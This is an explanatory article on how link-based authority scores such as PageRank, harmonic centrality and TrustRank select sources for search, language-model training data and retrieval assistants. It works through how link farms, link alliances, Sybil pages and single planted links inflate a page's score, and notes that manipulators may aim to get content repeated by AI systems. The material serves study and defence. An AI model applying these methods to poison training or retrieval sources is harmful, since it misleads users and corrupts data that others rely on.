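# How Well Authority-Weighted Source Selection Withstands Deliberate Manipulation

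## What authority weighting is and what it assumes

Authority weighting means preferring sources that other sources endorse more strongly. The system gives each source an authority score, which depends mostly on who links to it or cites it and hardly at all on what it contains. Web search engines adopted such scores in the late 1990s. People who build training data for language models now also select sources partly by authority, as do AI assistants that look up web pages before they answer. Because a high score brings readers and often money, people have tried to get one by deceit for more than twenty years.

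Two web pages might be equally relevant to the question of whether a certain garden shrub's berries are safe to eat, but one describes the berries as edible and the other as poisonous. A program cannot choose between the pages by comparing words, and it cannot test the berries, but it can use links from other sites. If a botanical garden links to the page with the warning and nobody links to the other page, those links are a reason to rank the warning first, and the program can use them without any knowledge of botany.

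Search Engine Land's *7 must-see Google Search ranking documents in antitrust trial exhibits* reproduces Google slides from 2016 with the line "We do not understand documents. We fake it." Google relied heavily on outside evidence instead, watching how people reacted to a document. Language models read far better than search software did then, but good reading alone is not enough to tell which of two fluent pages about a berry is correct. A search can also turn up far more relevant pages than a person can digest, which Kleinberg (1998) called the "Abundance Problem." The system therefore needs something besides relevance to choose a few, and Kleinberg proposed authority.

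In the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), notes from the antitrust case against Google, Nayak recalled reports that the search engine had ranked a Holocaust denier first for a query asking whether the Holocaust occurred. Google then changed its ranking so that reliable results came first.

### Pages, hosts and the link graph

A page is a single document with its own address. A host is a website identified by its host name, such as en.wikipedia.org, and may hold millions of pages. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) models the web as a graph of *N* pages connected by directed links. It counts multiple links from one page to another as one and ignores links from a page to itself. Each remaining link serves as an endorsement, which means anything that a scoring rule counts in a source's favour.

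The same model works when the nodes are whole sites, and Gyöngyi and colleagues ran their experiments on 31 million sites that the AltaVista search engine had crawled. The choice of unit matters for manipulation because a new page costs almost nothing, whereas a domain name costs at least a few dollars. *Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2011), a survey of about 250 publications, describes methods that therefore merge all pages under one domain into a single node, so that links among an owner's pages in that domain are not counted.

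### The PageRank formula

The best-known authority score is PageRank, which Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, presented in 1998 together with the prototype of Google. Earlier methods counted the links that pointed to a page. PageRank gives more weight to a link from a page that itself has a high score, and less to a link from a page that links to a great many others. In the notation of Gyöngyi and colleagues:

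$$r(p) = \alpha \sum_{q \to p} \frac{r(q)}{\omega(q)} + \frac{1-\alpha}{N}$$

Here $r(p)$ is the score of page $p$, and the sum runs over every page $q$ that links to $p$. The number of links leaving $q$ is $\omega(q)$, so each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. $N$ is the number of pages in the graph. The decay factor $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and Brin and Page usually set it to 0.85. The last term is a small fixed amount that every page receives even if no page links to it.

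Brin and Page explained the score through a "random surfer", an imaginary reader who keeps clicking on links at random and now and then gets bored and jumps to a random page. In the formula above the surfer follows a link with probability $\alpha$ and jumps with probability $1-\alpha$, and $r(p)$ is the share of time the surfer spends on $p$ in the long run. (Brin and Page printed the formula without the division by $N$, which changes the scale of the scores and leaves their order alone.)

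The berries make a web of three pages. *G* is the botanical garden's page, *P* the page with the warning, and *E* the page whose author calls the berries edible. *G* links to *P*. Both *P* and *E* link to *G*. With $\alpha$ = 0.85 and $N$ = 3, the fixed amount is 0.15/3 = 0.05, and the three scores are:

- $r(E) = 0.05$, since nobody links to *E*
- $r(P) = 0.05 + 0.85\,r(G)$
- $r(G) = 0.05 + 0.85\,(r(P) + r(E))$

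Substituting the first two lines into the third gives $r(G) = 0.135 + 0.7225\,r(G)$, so $r(G) = 0.135/0.2775 \approx 0.486$. The warning then scores 0.464 and the other page 0.050.

If whoever wrote *E* gets one link to it added to the garden's page, *G* will have two outgoing links instead of one, and each will carry half of what *G* passes on.

| Page | Score before | Score after one new link from *G* to *E* |
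|---|---|---|
| *G* (botanical garden) | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| *P* (poisonous) | 0.464 | 0.257 |
| *E* (edible) | 0.050 | 0.257 |

The edible page's score has risen fivefold and the warning has lost almost half its score, although no text about berries has changed. An endorsement like this, from an honest source to one the manipulator controls, is called an attack edge. On the real web, one link moves scores far less than in a graph of three pages, but the arithmetic is the same. A search engine starts from arbitrary scores and applies the formula repeatedly until they settle, which took a few hours for 26 million pages in 1998.

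Google still uses PageRank, but as a small part of a large ranking system. PPC Land's *Google court ruling reveals quality signals derived from webpage content*, citing the judge's opinion in the antitrust case, describes it as one element of a larger quality score. The US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) describes it as now a single signal "relating to distance from a known good source". That wording suggests a variant in which scores start from a seed set of sources that people have checked by hand, instead of from all pages equally.

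### Three kinds of chooser

For each query, a search engine scores pages by how well they fit the words and by their standing, then sorts them by the combined score. Kim described the fit, which Google calls topicality, as a combination of links, the terms in the document and users' clicks. Standing goes into a separate quality score that stays largely the same from query to query. Searchers see several results with the names of their hosts, so they can skip the first if they distrust it and open another. Because position is relative, a manipulator has to outscore the other pages that match the query.

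A pretraining filter is any rule that determines which web pages enter a language model's main training data, and in what proportion. It runs before anyone has asked the model a question, so it can't select pages for their relevance to a query. The filter may admit every document whose authority score is above a threshold, or it may use the score as a weight, so that text from well-endorsed hosts appears more often. If the filter uses only a threshold, a manipulator's document can get in without outscoring other documents. People who later use the model see neither the document nor its host.

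A retrieval-augmented assistant fetches documents, usually by web search, and writes its answer from them. For example, the notes of the call with Nayak report that in early 2025 Google's Gemini app could ground its responses in results from a fast retrieval system called FastSearch. The retrieval step picks a few pages out of billions, and the language model then selects which of their statements to use. The user gets a single answer instead of the ten links a search would have returned. Only fetched pages can affect that answer, and one page may supply all of it. Products differ in how much authority counts in the retrieval step, and neither Kim's account nor Nayak's is enough to tell how much it counts in Gemini.

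### Authority, relevance, quality and truth

A page's authority does not depend on the question being asked, unlike its relevance, which is how well it fits a particular question. *Web Spam Taxonomy*, by Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, calls authority "importance" and defines it as a page's global popularity, which search engines often infer from links. A botanical garden's page on shrubs is irrelevant to a question about tax law, but its authority is unchanged.

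Quality, in the sense of how well a page serves its reader, is harder to define. Google listed it on an internal slide as a separate aspect of search quality, next to relevance, popularity and authority. The company learned the difference from content farms, which, Kim recalled, paid students 50 cents an article and produced thousands of articles on each topic. By Nayak's account, the signal they exploited was based partly on how many other documents linked to a document. Google responded with a team whose job was to determine which source was authoritative. Castillo and Davison treat quality and manipulation as independent axes, and cite bmw.de and ricoh.de as good sites that had nonetheless spammed. Google temporarily removed both from its index in 2006.

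PageRank is a poor guide to whether a website's facts are accurate. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015) describes an attempt by Google researchers to score websites by the accuracy of their facts. Their software extracted 2.8 billion simple statements from more than two billion pages, each made of a subject, a property and a value (such as a person, a place of birth and a city). It then estimated at the same time whether it had read each statement correctly, whether the statement was true, and how accurate the website was. Across 2,000 randomly selected websites, the researchers found this accuracy score and PageRank "almost orthogonal", meaning that knowing one gave next to no information about the other.

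The result is striking but narrow. The accuracy score is an estimate, and it covers only plain facts that software can extract. A random sample of websites also consists mostly of obscure ones, so the few best-endorsed sites could still be more accurate than the rest. But the comparison does rule out treating an authority score as a measurement of truth. In the berry example, the garden's link helps only because the garden's staff know about plants and chose their links carefully.

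### What a manipulator wants and controls

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina define spamming as deliberate action meant to win a page "unjustifiably favorable relevance or importance", given the page's true value. The distinction between spamming and ordinary promotion is unclear. Castillo and Davison quote a 2001 test that defines an honest practice as "anything that would still be done if search engines did not exist". Much of the search optimization industry fails that test, but search engines tolerate some of its practices.

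Most people who manipulate search results want money. Castillo and Davison cite a 2005 estimate that a typical spammer earned a few dollars per sale through shopping affiliate programs, about 6 dollars per sale of Viagra, and 20 to 40 dollars per new member of a pornographic site. At these rates, a spammer needs millions of page views and has to keep costs low. Others have political aims. During the 2004 US presidential election, a coordinated campaign by bloggers made George W. Bush's home page the first result for "miserable failure". When the target is a language model or an assistant, manipulators aim to get a page's content repeated rather than to get the page seen, since the user may never open it.

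Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina divide web pages into three kinds by how much control a manipulator has over them. The manipulator fully controls its own pages, but they cost something to maintain. Accessible pages belong to others, but the manipulator can add a little to them, such as a comment under a blog post. The manipulator cannot change inaccessible pages, which are the great majority. Search engines also keep the details of their ranking secret, so Castillo and Davison conclude that the manipulator's best strategy is to try to influence any signal the engine might be using.

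### Five assumptions

Authority weighting protects a chooser against such people only as far as the following assumptions hold.

1. **Trusted sources seldom endorse bad ones.** Gyöngyi and colleagues call this the approximate isolation of good pages, and their reason for it is simple: people who build useful pages have little cause to link to pages that exist to mislead search engines. The reverse does not hold, since spammers link to reputable pages freely. Exceptions arise where outsiders can write on a good page, or where a spam site offers something useful enough to attract honest links. There is also the awkward fact that an ordinary link carries no sign of approval or disapproval. On Epinions, a site where members' opinions can serve as links, researchers got substantially different PageRank scores when they counted negative opinions along with positive ones.

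2. **Endorsement is costly to forge or obtain.** On the open web this is false by default. Castillo and Davison write that hyperlinks cost essentially nothing to create and that all the standard link-based scores are trivial or easy to game without countermeasures. In one study they cite, 11 of the top 20 pages out of 100 million owed their PageRank to link manipulation, of which the link farm, a group of pages made to raise a target's score, is the usual form. Designers can restore some cost by counting scarce things such as domain names or network addresses, though Computing Reviews' *Adversarial Information Retrieval* notes that this does not fully solve the problem. What matters in the end is the cost relative to the gain.

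3. **A host's standing is evidence about each page on it.** Systems lean on this because most pages have few links of their own. Kim described Google's quality score as largely related to the site. The inference is sound where one editor answers for everything on the host and weak where thousands of strangers write there, as on Wikipedia. Castillo and Davison point out that most trust models assess whoever produces the content, while the real goal is to know how far to trust a particular piece of it. A manipulator who gets text onto a trusted host that somebody else built gains borrowed authority.

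4. **A source with little weight has little influence.** In web search this rests on the habits of readers. Spirin and Han, in *Survey on Web Spam Detection*, cite older studies in which searchers requested only the first page of results for 85 percent of queries and clicked only the first three to five links. Even there the assumption fails for unusual questions. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina observe that when a query contains rare terms, so few pages match that one with a low score can still appear near the top. For a training set or an assistant, readers' habits offer no such protection, and whether a low-weight document matters becomes a question for experiment.

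5. **Errors can be corrected once they are found.** A search engine that identifies a spam page stops crawling it and drops its content from the index, and the next searcher no longer sees it. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe the detection work behind this as expensive and slow, but the repair itself is quick. An assistant that searches the live web can benefit from the same repair. A language model that has already trained on the page does not: deleting the document from the training set leaves the finished model as it was.

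## Fake endorsements and what they can gain

Links are so easy to create that one person with a script can generate a million pages and choose where each one links. How much authority those pages produce depends on the scoring formula, and for PageRank it can be calculated with a few lines of algebra.

### The yield of a link farm

Someone who owns many pages collects PageRank's small fixed amount many times over and can use links to send it to one place. In the standard link farm, every farm page links to a single target and to nothing else, and the target links back to every farm page. *Link Analysis*, a textbook chapter, derives the target's score, as do Leskovec and Ghashami (2023), in *Mining Massive Datasets*, the slides of a Stanford course. The derivation uses five quantities:

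- $M$, the number of farm pages
- $N$, the number of pages on the whole web, farm included
- $\beta$, the damping factor, which the PageRank formula above wrote as $\alpha$: the share of its score that a page passes on through its links
- $x$, the score that reaches the target through links from outside the farm
- $y$, the score of the target

The target passes on $\beta y$ and divides it equally among the $M$ farm pages. Each farm page also gets the fixed amount, so its score is

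$$\frac{\beta y}{M} + \frac{1-\beta}{N}$$

The target receives $x$ from outside, plus $\beta$ times the score of every farm page. (It gets the fixed amount too, but one page's worth is small enough to ignore.) Therefore

$$y = x + \beta M\left(\frac{\beta y}{M} + \frac{1-\beta}{N}\right) = x + \beta^2 y + \beta(1-\beta)\frac{M}{N}$$

Moving $\beta^2 y$ to the left and dividing by $1-\beta^2$, which equals $(1-\beta)(1+\beta)$, gives

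$$y = \frac{x}{1-\beta^2} + \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\cdot\frac{M}{N}$$

At the usual $\beta$ = 0.85 this comes to $y = 3.6x + 0.46\,M/N$.

Suppose a spammer owns a million pages on a web of a billion, and the target's only links come from those pages. Then $M/N$ is 0.001 and the target scores 0.00046. All the scores on the web add up to 1, so the average page scores one billionth, and the target scores about 460,000 times as much.

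Score circulates between the farm pages and the target. Each farm page receives a fixed $0.15/N$ and sends 85 percent of it, or $0.1275/N$, to the target. The target sends 85 percent of its score back, and the farm pages return 85 percent of what they get, so about 72 percent survives each round trip. Over all rounds, each farm page adds $0.1275/(1-0.7225)$, or about 0.46, times $1/N$ to the target's score. The farm as a whole gets exactly its numerical share, a thousandth of all score for a thousandth of all pages, but its links gather 46 percent of that share on the target. Leskovec and Ghashami's slides conclude that a large enough number of farm pages $M$ makes the target's score $y$ as large as one wants. This slightly overstates the effect, because farm pages also count towards $N$, so $y$ can't exceed 0.46 of all score even if the spammer owns nearly the whole web. A spammer who only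 has to outscore other pages about a garden shrub needs far less than that.

The other term in the formula, $3.6x$, is the target's gain from real links. If an outside page has 100,000 times the average score and 50 outgoing links, one of which leads to the target, that link delivers 1,700 times the average page's score, and the farm's circulation raises this to about 6,100. The spammer would need some 13,000 more farm pages to get the same gain without the link. The multiplier hardly depends on the farm's size, since a few pages can return score to the target as well as a million can.

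Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) proved in *Link Spam Alliances* that, for a given set of pages, the target scores highest when every farm page links only to the target and the target links only to pages in the farm, because any other link diverts score. They also assumed that farm size is always limited, because domain registration, hosting, hardware and the spammer's time all cost money. According to Computing Reviews, this limit is loose because an owner can spread the cost of domain names and network addresses by creating many host names within one domain and placing many domains at one address. Free blog hosting removes even that cost.

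A farm normally needs at least one link from outside because, as *Link Analysis* points out, a typical search engine would not crawl it otherwise. A comment under somebody's blog post can supply that link. The spammer therefore needs very little help from honest sites, though the formula shows that additional help is worth buying.

### Link alliances

Spammers can gain more from their link farms by connecting them. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina calculated how much more, first for two farms and then for larger groups. They note that spammers cooperate in this way either because both benefit or because one pays the other.

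The table applies their formulas to farms of 1,000 and 3,000 pages, with $\beta$ = 0.85. The average web page scores 1.

| Arrangement | Target of the 1,000-page farm | Target of the 3,000-page farm |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate farms | 460 | 1,379 |
| Every farm page links to both targets | 919 | 919 |
| The targets link to each other and no longer to their farm pages | 1,632 | 1,770 |

Sharing the farm pages only averages the two targets' scores, so the owner of the larger farm loses. When the targets instead link to each other and drop their links to the farm pages, both owners gain, and the smaller target's score more than triples. The two farms contain 4,002 pages, and under all three arrangements they hold the same total score, equal to that of 4,002 average pages. In separate farms, however, more than half of that total sits on farm pages that searchers aren't meant to see. Once the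 targets stop linking back, each farm page keeps only its fixed amount and the rest circulates between the two targets, which Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina call better "housekeeping".

They then compared two ways of linking the targets of ten farms, ranging from 1,000 to 10,000 pages. If every target links to every other, all ten gain. The score of the smallest farm's target rises from 460 to about 4,150, and that of the largest farm's from 4,600 to 5,200. If the targets instead form a ring, each linking only to the next, the smallest farm's target still rises to about 3,580, but the largest farm's falls to 4,320. The largest farm's owner would do better alone, and might leave, take pages offline or demand payment from the other members in return for staying.

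An alliance also has reason to turn away small newcomers. Two allied farms with 20 and 10 pages benefit from a third only if it has at least 16. In general, a newcomer to a fully connected alliance has to be somewhat larger than the average member. These results apply to spammers who know the formula and calculate correctly, which real ones may not do, but they explain why trading links makes sense for people who would otherwise compete.

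Four targets can also link to one another in 1,606 ways that all capture the maximum total score. With 100 farm pages each, an individual target's score ranges from 32 to 165 average pages, depending on the pattern, and the possible values cover that range fairly evenly. The partners can therefore divide the total score almost as they please. Because the structures vary so much, a search engine can't look for one characteristic shape. Zhou and Pei (2009), in *Link Spam Target Detection Using Page Farms*, suggest that perfect farms may be uncommon because a search engine can detect them easily, and that a spammer may alter the pattern and still keep most of the score. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina give an example of such a disguise, a tangle of pages that analysis reveals to be seven small allied farms.

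The paper addresses whether publishing it would help spammers, and says that they already used all of these techniques widely. Its contribution was to measure the effect.

### Spam at the top of a real ranking

*Link Analysis* argues that link manipulation can lift a spam page from the bottom of the ranking to the middle, but that a place near the top is "essentially impossible" in practice. Leskovec and Ghashami illustrate this with a shirt-seller who makes 1,000 pages with links about movies and still can't outrank IMDb, the film database.

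An early experiment contradicts the general claim. Eiron, McCurley and Tomlin reported the 11 manipulated pages in the top 20, mentioned earlier, in 2004. According to Spirin and Han, all 11 were pornographic websites. The finding concerns the top of the list, where a person looking for trustworthy pages might begin.

The shirt-seller's failure is a matter of scale. A farm of a thousand pages gives its target the score of about 460 average pages, far less than that of a site that half the web links to. A farm of a million pages gives it the score of about 460,000. Farms of that size were within reach, given how much spam there was. Spirin and Han cite estimates that spam made up between 6 and 22 percent of the web, and a finding that it made up 70 percent of pages in the .biz domain.

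The experiment has limits as evidence. It covers one crawl, more than twenty years old, and ranks pages across all subjects by PageRank alone. A search engine also matches pages to the query, so someone who searched for shrubs would not have seen these 11 sites. Search engines since then have also been able to remove known spam before using PageRank. Still, the experiment shows that nothing in the formula itself prevents bought or manufactured links from lifting a page to the top.

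### Looking for a better formula

Kleinberg's HITS, the main early alternative to PageRank, is even easier for spammers to exploit. It gives each page two scores. A page has a high authority score if good hubs link to it, and a high hub score if it links to good authorities. Because a page's owner completely controls its outgoing links, a spammer can raise the hub score directly. Spirin and Han describe spammers who copied an entire web directory, such as the Yahoo! Directory. The copy scores highly as a hub because it links to many respected sites, so adding a link from it to the target raises the target's authority score. *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018) cites a report that HITS was unusable by 2007 for this reason.

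Another idea is to remove the fixed amount from PageRank, since link farms depend on it. Farach-Colton and colleagues show how sensitive the score is to that term even when nobody cheats. Suppose one link from page *u* to page *v* is replaced with a great many two-step routes, each passing through a separate new page. A surfer who only followed links would reach *v* about as often as before. Under PageRank, the surfer also jumps to random pages, including the new ones, which lead straight to *v*, so the score of *v* can rise almost without limit relative to what it was. But Brin and Page needed the jumps, because without them the surfer's long-run behaviour is not defined on the real web, which has dead ends and regions that no link leaves.

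### The theorem on fake identities

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) showed that a whole class of formulas must fail. The paper studied peer-to-peer networks, where users who do not know one another rely on reputation scores. One user can open many fake accounts, which computer scientists call Sybils, and have them praise each other. The same mathematics applies to accounts, pages and hosts, because each can be treated as a node that endorses other nodes through links.

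The theorem depends on how Cheng and Friedman define three terms.

- A rule is *symmetric* if it scores nodes only by their place in the pattern of links. If somebody swaps the names of the nodes and leaves the pattern alone, the scores move with the positions. PageRank is symmetric in this sense, as are HITS and a simple count of incoming links.
- A rule is *non-trivial* if it gives different scores to at least two nodes in some network. A rule that scores everybody the same can't be manipulated and is of no use.
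- A rule is *rank-sybilproof* if fakes never help anyone overtake or draw level. More exactly, suppose one node scores below another. The owner of the lower node may add any number of fakes and arrange the links among its own nodes freely, but may not alter what honest nodes link to. The rule is rank-sybilproof if no node of that owner ever reaches the score of the higher one.

The theorem, which Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, repeats in lecture notes, is that no non-trivial symmetric rule is rank-sybilproof.

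The berry example is large enough to show the single trick behind the proof. The page with the lowest score is *E*, which lists the berries as edible. Its owner copies all three pages and links the copies to each other exactly as the originals are linked, so the web becomes two identical triangles of pages. A symmetric rule scores pages only by the pattern of links, and the copy of *G* occupies the same position in that pattern as *G*, so it must receive the same score. The owner of *E* now has a page that ranks level with the botanical garden's.

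Under PageRank, doubling the web halves every score, so *G* falls from 0.486 to 0.243 and its copy also gets 0.243. The owner of *E* used to hold 5 percent of the total score and now holds 52.5 percent, because the three copies hold 50 percent and *E* holds 2.5 percent. The argument uses the PageRank formula only to calculate these numbers, so a more sophisticated symmetric formula would have the same weakness.

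Farach-Colton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by modeling what an attack costs. In their model, a spammer can create new pages and change the links on pages it owns for free, but must pay to acquire anybody else's page, and a set of trusted pages is not for sale. They calculate spam resistance by taking the price of the purchased pages as a share of the price of everything a spammer could buy, and dividing it by the share of all score that the spammer captures. With a resistance of 0.1, capturing a fifth of all score would cost at least a fiftieth of the total price. They proved that every rule that ignores the trusted set has a resistance of zero.

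Their argument also starts from two copies of a web, but it does not require symmetry. Any rule must give at least half of the total score to one of the copies. If that copy is the spammer's and the other is the honest web, the spammer has obtained at least half the score without buying anything. Scoring pages partly by their names, for instance, would therefore not help unless the names carried information about whom to trust.

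The theorem is more useful to designers than to spammers, because designers can use it to rule out improvements that are not worth looking for. Nobody is going to duplicate the web, and the theorem doesn't show what a hundred fakes could do. A copy that no honest page links to is also somewhat artificial, because a crawler that starts from known sites and follows links would never find it. In that respect even an ordinary crawler relies on a trusted set, though a spammer can get past it by posting a link through an unmoderated comment form.

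Cheng and Friedman's *Manipulability of PageRank under Sybil Strategies* (2006) measures how much a page gains when its owner uses fakes in the best possible way. This is again the link farm, so the formula derived above shows who benefits most. Adding 100 fakes raises the score of an average page about fiftyfold if the page had been getting none of its own score back through links. A page that already has 10,000 times the average score rises only 3.6-fold with the same 100 fakes, nearly all of it from circulation. A small number of fakes therefore multiplies an obscure page's score more than a popular one's. A popular page gains mainly from the returning links, and a handful of fakes is enough to provide them.

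The theorem leaves two possible defences. One is to make identities too hard to obtain in the numbers an attacker needs. The other is to give up symmetry and treat certain nodes differently from the start. At the extreme, Farach-Colton and colleagues describe a rule that gives score only to trusted pages. No spammer can gain from it, but it is useless for ranking the rest of the web. TrustRank is a compromise that lets score spread outwards from pages that people have checked. In a peer-to-peer market, scores can be calculated separately for each user, with that user as the starting point. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, calls such full personalization necessary for a Sybil-proof system.

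### Harmonic centrality

A symmetric formula can't be proof against fakes, but it can still make them less profitable. Harmonic centrality is the most important candidate, partly because Common Crawl, the non-profit archive from which much language-model training text comes, uses it to rank hosts. The score of a page $p$ is

$$h(p) = \sum_{q \neq p} \frac{1}{d(q,p)}$$

where $d(q,p)$ is the distance from $q$ to $p$, meaning the smallest number of links that a reader has to follow to get from $q$ to $p$. A page that links directly to $p$ adds 1 to the score, a page two links away adds 1/2, a page three links away adds 1/3, and a page from which no route leads to $p$ adds nothing. In the original berry web, *P* and *E* both link to *G*, so *G* scores 2. *G* links to *P*, and *E* is two links away from *P*, so *P* scores 1.5. No page links to *E*, which scores 0.

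Boldi and Vigna, who proposed the measure in *Axioms for Centrality* (2014), tested a range of centrality measures against three basic properties that they thought any such measure should have. Only harmonic centrality had all three. They also compared the measures in a search task, where harmonic centrality gave a high-quality signal. That result is weak evidence about spam because the pages came from US government sites, and *Link Analysis* recommends .gov as one of the domains that are hard for spammers to enter.

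A better reason to expect less spam near the top is that even a million farm pages add little compared with the harmonic scores ordinary pages already have. A farm page that links to the target is one link away and adds exactly 1 to its score, so a million of them add a million. Zhou and Pei cite a crawl of 203 million pages with a core of more than 56 million, where links lead from any page to any other, and an estimate that pages are 19 links apart on average. At those figures, a web of a billion pages would have a core of about 276 million, and each page in it would score at least 276 million divided by 19, or 14.5 million. The farm's million is therefore at most 7 percent of an ordinary core page's score.

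Farm pages help a target much more under PageRank than under harmonic centrality. Under PageRank, two pages that link only to each other have the average score, and each further farm page raises the target's score by almost half that average. Under harmonic centrality, a farm cut off from the rest of the web would need more than 14 million pages for its target to equal a core page. Links from the target back to the farm do not help, since they do not shorten any route to the target. Alliances help little, because if two targets link to each other, each page in the partner's farm is two links away and adds a half to the target's score. The two-copies argument still applies, as it must to any symmetric rule, but the spammer has to build on roughly the scale of the web.

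Nearly all of a page's harmonic score therefore comes from honest pages that can reach it, so a single link from an honest page is very valuable. If a hub links to the target, any page that can reach the hub in $d$ links can reach the target in at most $d+1$. That page adds $1/d$ to the hub's score and at least $1/(d+1)$ to the target's, which is at least half as much.

Consider a hub that 1,000 pages link to directly, with another 100,000 pages two links away and 10 million three links away. Its harmonic score is

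$$1{,}000 + \frac{100{,}000}{2} + \frac{10{,}000{,}000}{3} \approx 3.38 \text{ million}$$

Now the hub adds a link to a page that no other page links to. The hub itself contributes 1, and everything else is one link further away:

$$1 + \frac{1{,}000}{2} + \frac{100{,}000}{3} + \frac{10{,}000{,}000}{4} \approx 2.53 \text{ million}$$

One link gives an unknown page 75 percent of the hub's score, even if the hub has 10,000 other outgoing links, because distance does not depend on how many links a page has. PageRank would have divided the hub's score among all its links.

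| | PageRank | Harmonic centrality |
|---|---|---|
| A million farm pages, no outside link | 460,000 times the score of an average page | At most 7 percent of the score of a page in the web's core |
| One link from a hub with 10,000 outgoing links | 0.0085 percent of the hub's score | 75 percent of the hub's score |

The same thing happens in the berry web when *G* adds a link to *E*. The harmonic score of *E* jumps from 0 to 1.5, the same as the warning's. The warning's own score doesn't change, whereas under PageRank it fell by almost half. The linking page doesn't have to be famous either. When most routes are long, one extra step matters little, and a page 19 links away from another passes on 95 percent of that page's contribution. Fake pages, even a million of them, are much less useful to a spammer under harmonic centrality than under PageRank, but it helps the spammer much more to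 find one careless editor or one well-connected site where anybody can post a link.

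## Trust that starts from checked sources

Cheng and Friedman's theorem does not apply to TrustRank, which Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed in 2004, because TrustRank treats a seed set of hand-checked pages differently from all other pages. Its protection depends on the first of the five assumptions, that trusted sources seldom endorse bad ones.

### How TrustRank works

Nobody can check the whole web by hand, so TrustRank first picks candidate seed pages to check. A useful seed leads to many other pages through its links. Gyöngyi and colleagues find such pages by reversing every link and running PageRank on the reversed graph, a method they call inverse PageRank. A page scores highly if it links to many pages that themselves link to many pages. The researchers also considered choosing the pages with the highest ordinary PageRank, since trust from those would flow to pages searchers are likely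 to see. On artificial webs, inverse PageRank chose slightly better seeds.

A person then goes through the best candidates and labels each one good or bad. The good ones become seeds, and trust spreads from them under two rules:

- **Damping.** The further a page is from a seed, the less certain it is that the page is good, so every link passes on only a fraction of the trust. With a fraction of 0.85, a page one link away from a seed gets 0.85 and a page two links away gets 0.72.
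- **Splitting.** People who put hundreds of links on a page tend to choose each one less carefully than people who put up three. A page therefore divides its trust equally among the pages it links to.

PageRank already does both, so TrustRank needs only one change to the formula:

$$t(p) = \alpha \sum_{q \to p} \frac{t(q)}{\omega(q)} + (1-\alpha)\,d(p)$$

The value of $d(p)$ is 1 divided by the number of seeds if $p$ is a seed, and 0 otherwise. When the random surfer stops following links, it now jumps to a seed instead of to any page.

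Gyöngyi and colleagues illustrate the method on a web of seven pages, in which good page 4 has been tricked into linking to bad page 5. Inverse PageRank nominates pages 2, 4 and 5, and the person checking them rejects page 5. The final scores are:

| Page | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | good | good, seed | good | good, seed | bad | bad | bad |
| TrustRank score | 0 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

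Page 1 scores zero because no page links to it. Page 5 scores higher than a legitimate page, even though a human reviewer judged it bad. TrustRank uses that judgment only to keep page 5 out of the seed set. Later methods that spread distrust as well as trust make more use of it.

### The AltaVista experiment

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on their 31 million AltaVista sites, which held the several billion pages the search engine had indexed by August 2003. The top of the inverse PageRank list was full of spam because spammers had copied the entire DMOZ Open Directory, just as they had copied a web directory to manipulate HITS. The researchers took the first 25,000 sites and discarded those that no major web directory listed, which left about 7,900. They examined the top 1,250 by hand and accepted 178 as seeds. Besides being free of spam, a seed had to belong to an identifiable institution,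 such as a government body, a university or a company, because such sites seemed less likely to deteriorate.

To measure the result, the researchers sorted all sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 buckets, each with 5 percent of the total PageRank. The first bucket contained only 86 sites and the last contained 5 million. They drew 50 sites at random from each bucket, and one researcher spent weeks classifying the 1,000 sites. Of these, 748 were usable, including 135 that were spam. The unusable sites included 22 hosts of personal pages, which had too many different writers for the host as a whole to be classified as good or bad.

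"Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" sorts sites into buckets by PageRank, then sorts them by TrustRank into buckets of matching sizes. Under PageRank, spam made up almost 20 percent of the usable sample sites in the second bucket and 50 percent in the ninth and tenth. Under TrustRank, the first five buckets held virtually no spam, and the share rose further down, to 31 percent in the eleventh. Spam sites that PageRank had put in the second bucket fell by seven buckets on average under TrustRank.

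This is strong evidence that TrustRank reduces spam at the top of a ranking. TrustRank is much less useful for deciding which sites to admit. Keeping only the first ten TrustRank buckets would have raised the share of good sites in the sample from 82 to 86 percent, while discarding 45 percent of the good ones. The spam in the experiment also dated from before TrustRank existed, so nobody had designed it to get past a seed set.

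### What seeds do to a link farm

The link-farm formula had one term for the number of farm pages, $M$, and another for the score $x$ that reaches the target from outside. Once the fixed amount goes only to seeds, a farm page has nothing except what the target sends it, which is $\beta y/M$. The target's score becomes

$$y = x + \beta M \cdot \frac{\beta y}{M} = x + \beta^2 y, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y = \frac{x}{1-\beta^2} \approx 3.6x \text{ at } \beta = 0.85$$

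The term in $M$ is gone, so a farm with no links from outside scores zero, however many pages it has. But a farm of any size still multiplies the score it receives from outside by 3.6.

In the berry web, let the botanical garden's page *G* be the only seed. *P* is again the page with the warning, and *E* is the page that calls the berries edible.

| | *G* | *P* | *E* | Fake page *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
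| No link from *G* to *E* | 0.541 | 0.459 | 0 | – |
| *G* links to *E* | 0.541 | 0.230 | 0.230 | – |
| *G* links to *E*, and *E* and *F* link only to each other | 0.235 | 0.100 | 0.360 | 0.306 |

Without a link from the garden, the owner of *E* gains no trust, however many pages they create. With that link, a single fake page (*F*) is enough to raise *E* above the warning and even the garden, because a surfer who reaches either *E* or *F* keeps moving between the two until they get bored.

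On the real web, the effect of one link is smaller but still large. With 178 seeds among 31 million sites, each seed scores at least 0.15/178. If a seed has 100 outgoing links and one leads to a spammer's target, the target scores at least 800 times the average site's score once the farm amplifies the score passed through that link. Under plain PageRank, the spammer would need about 1,700 farm sites to reach the same score.

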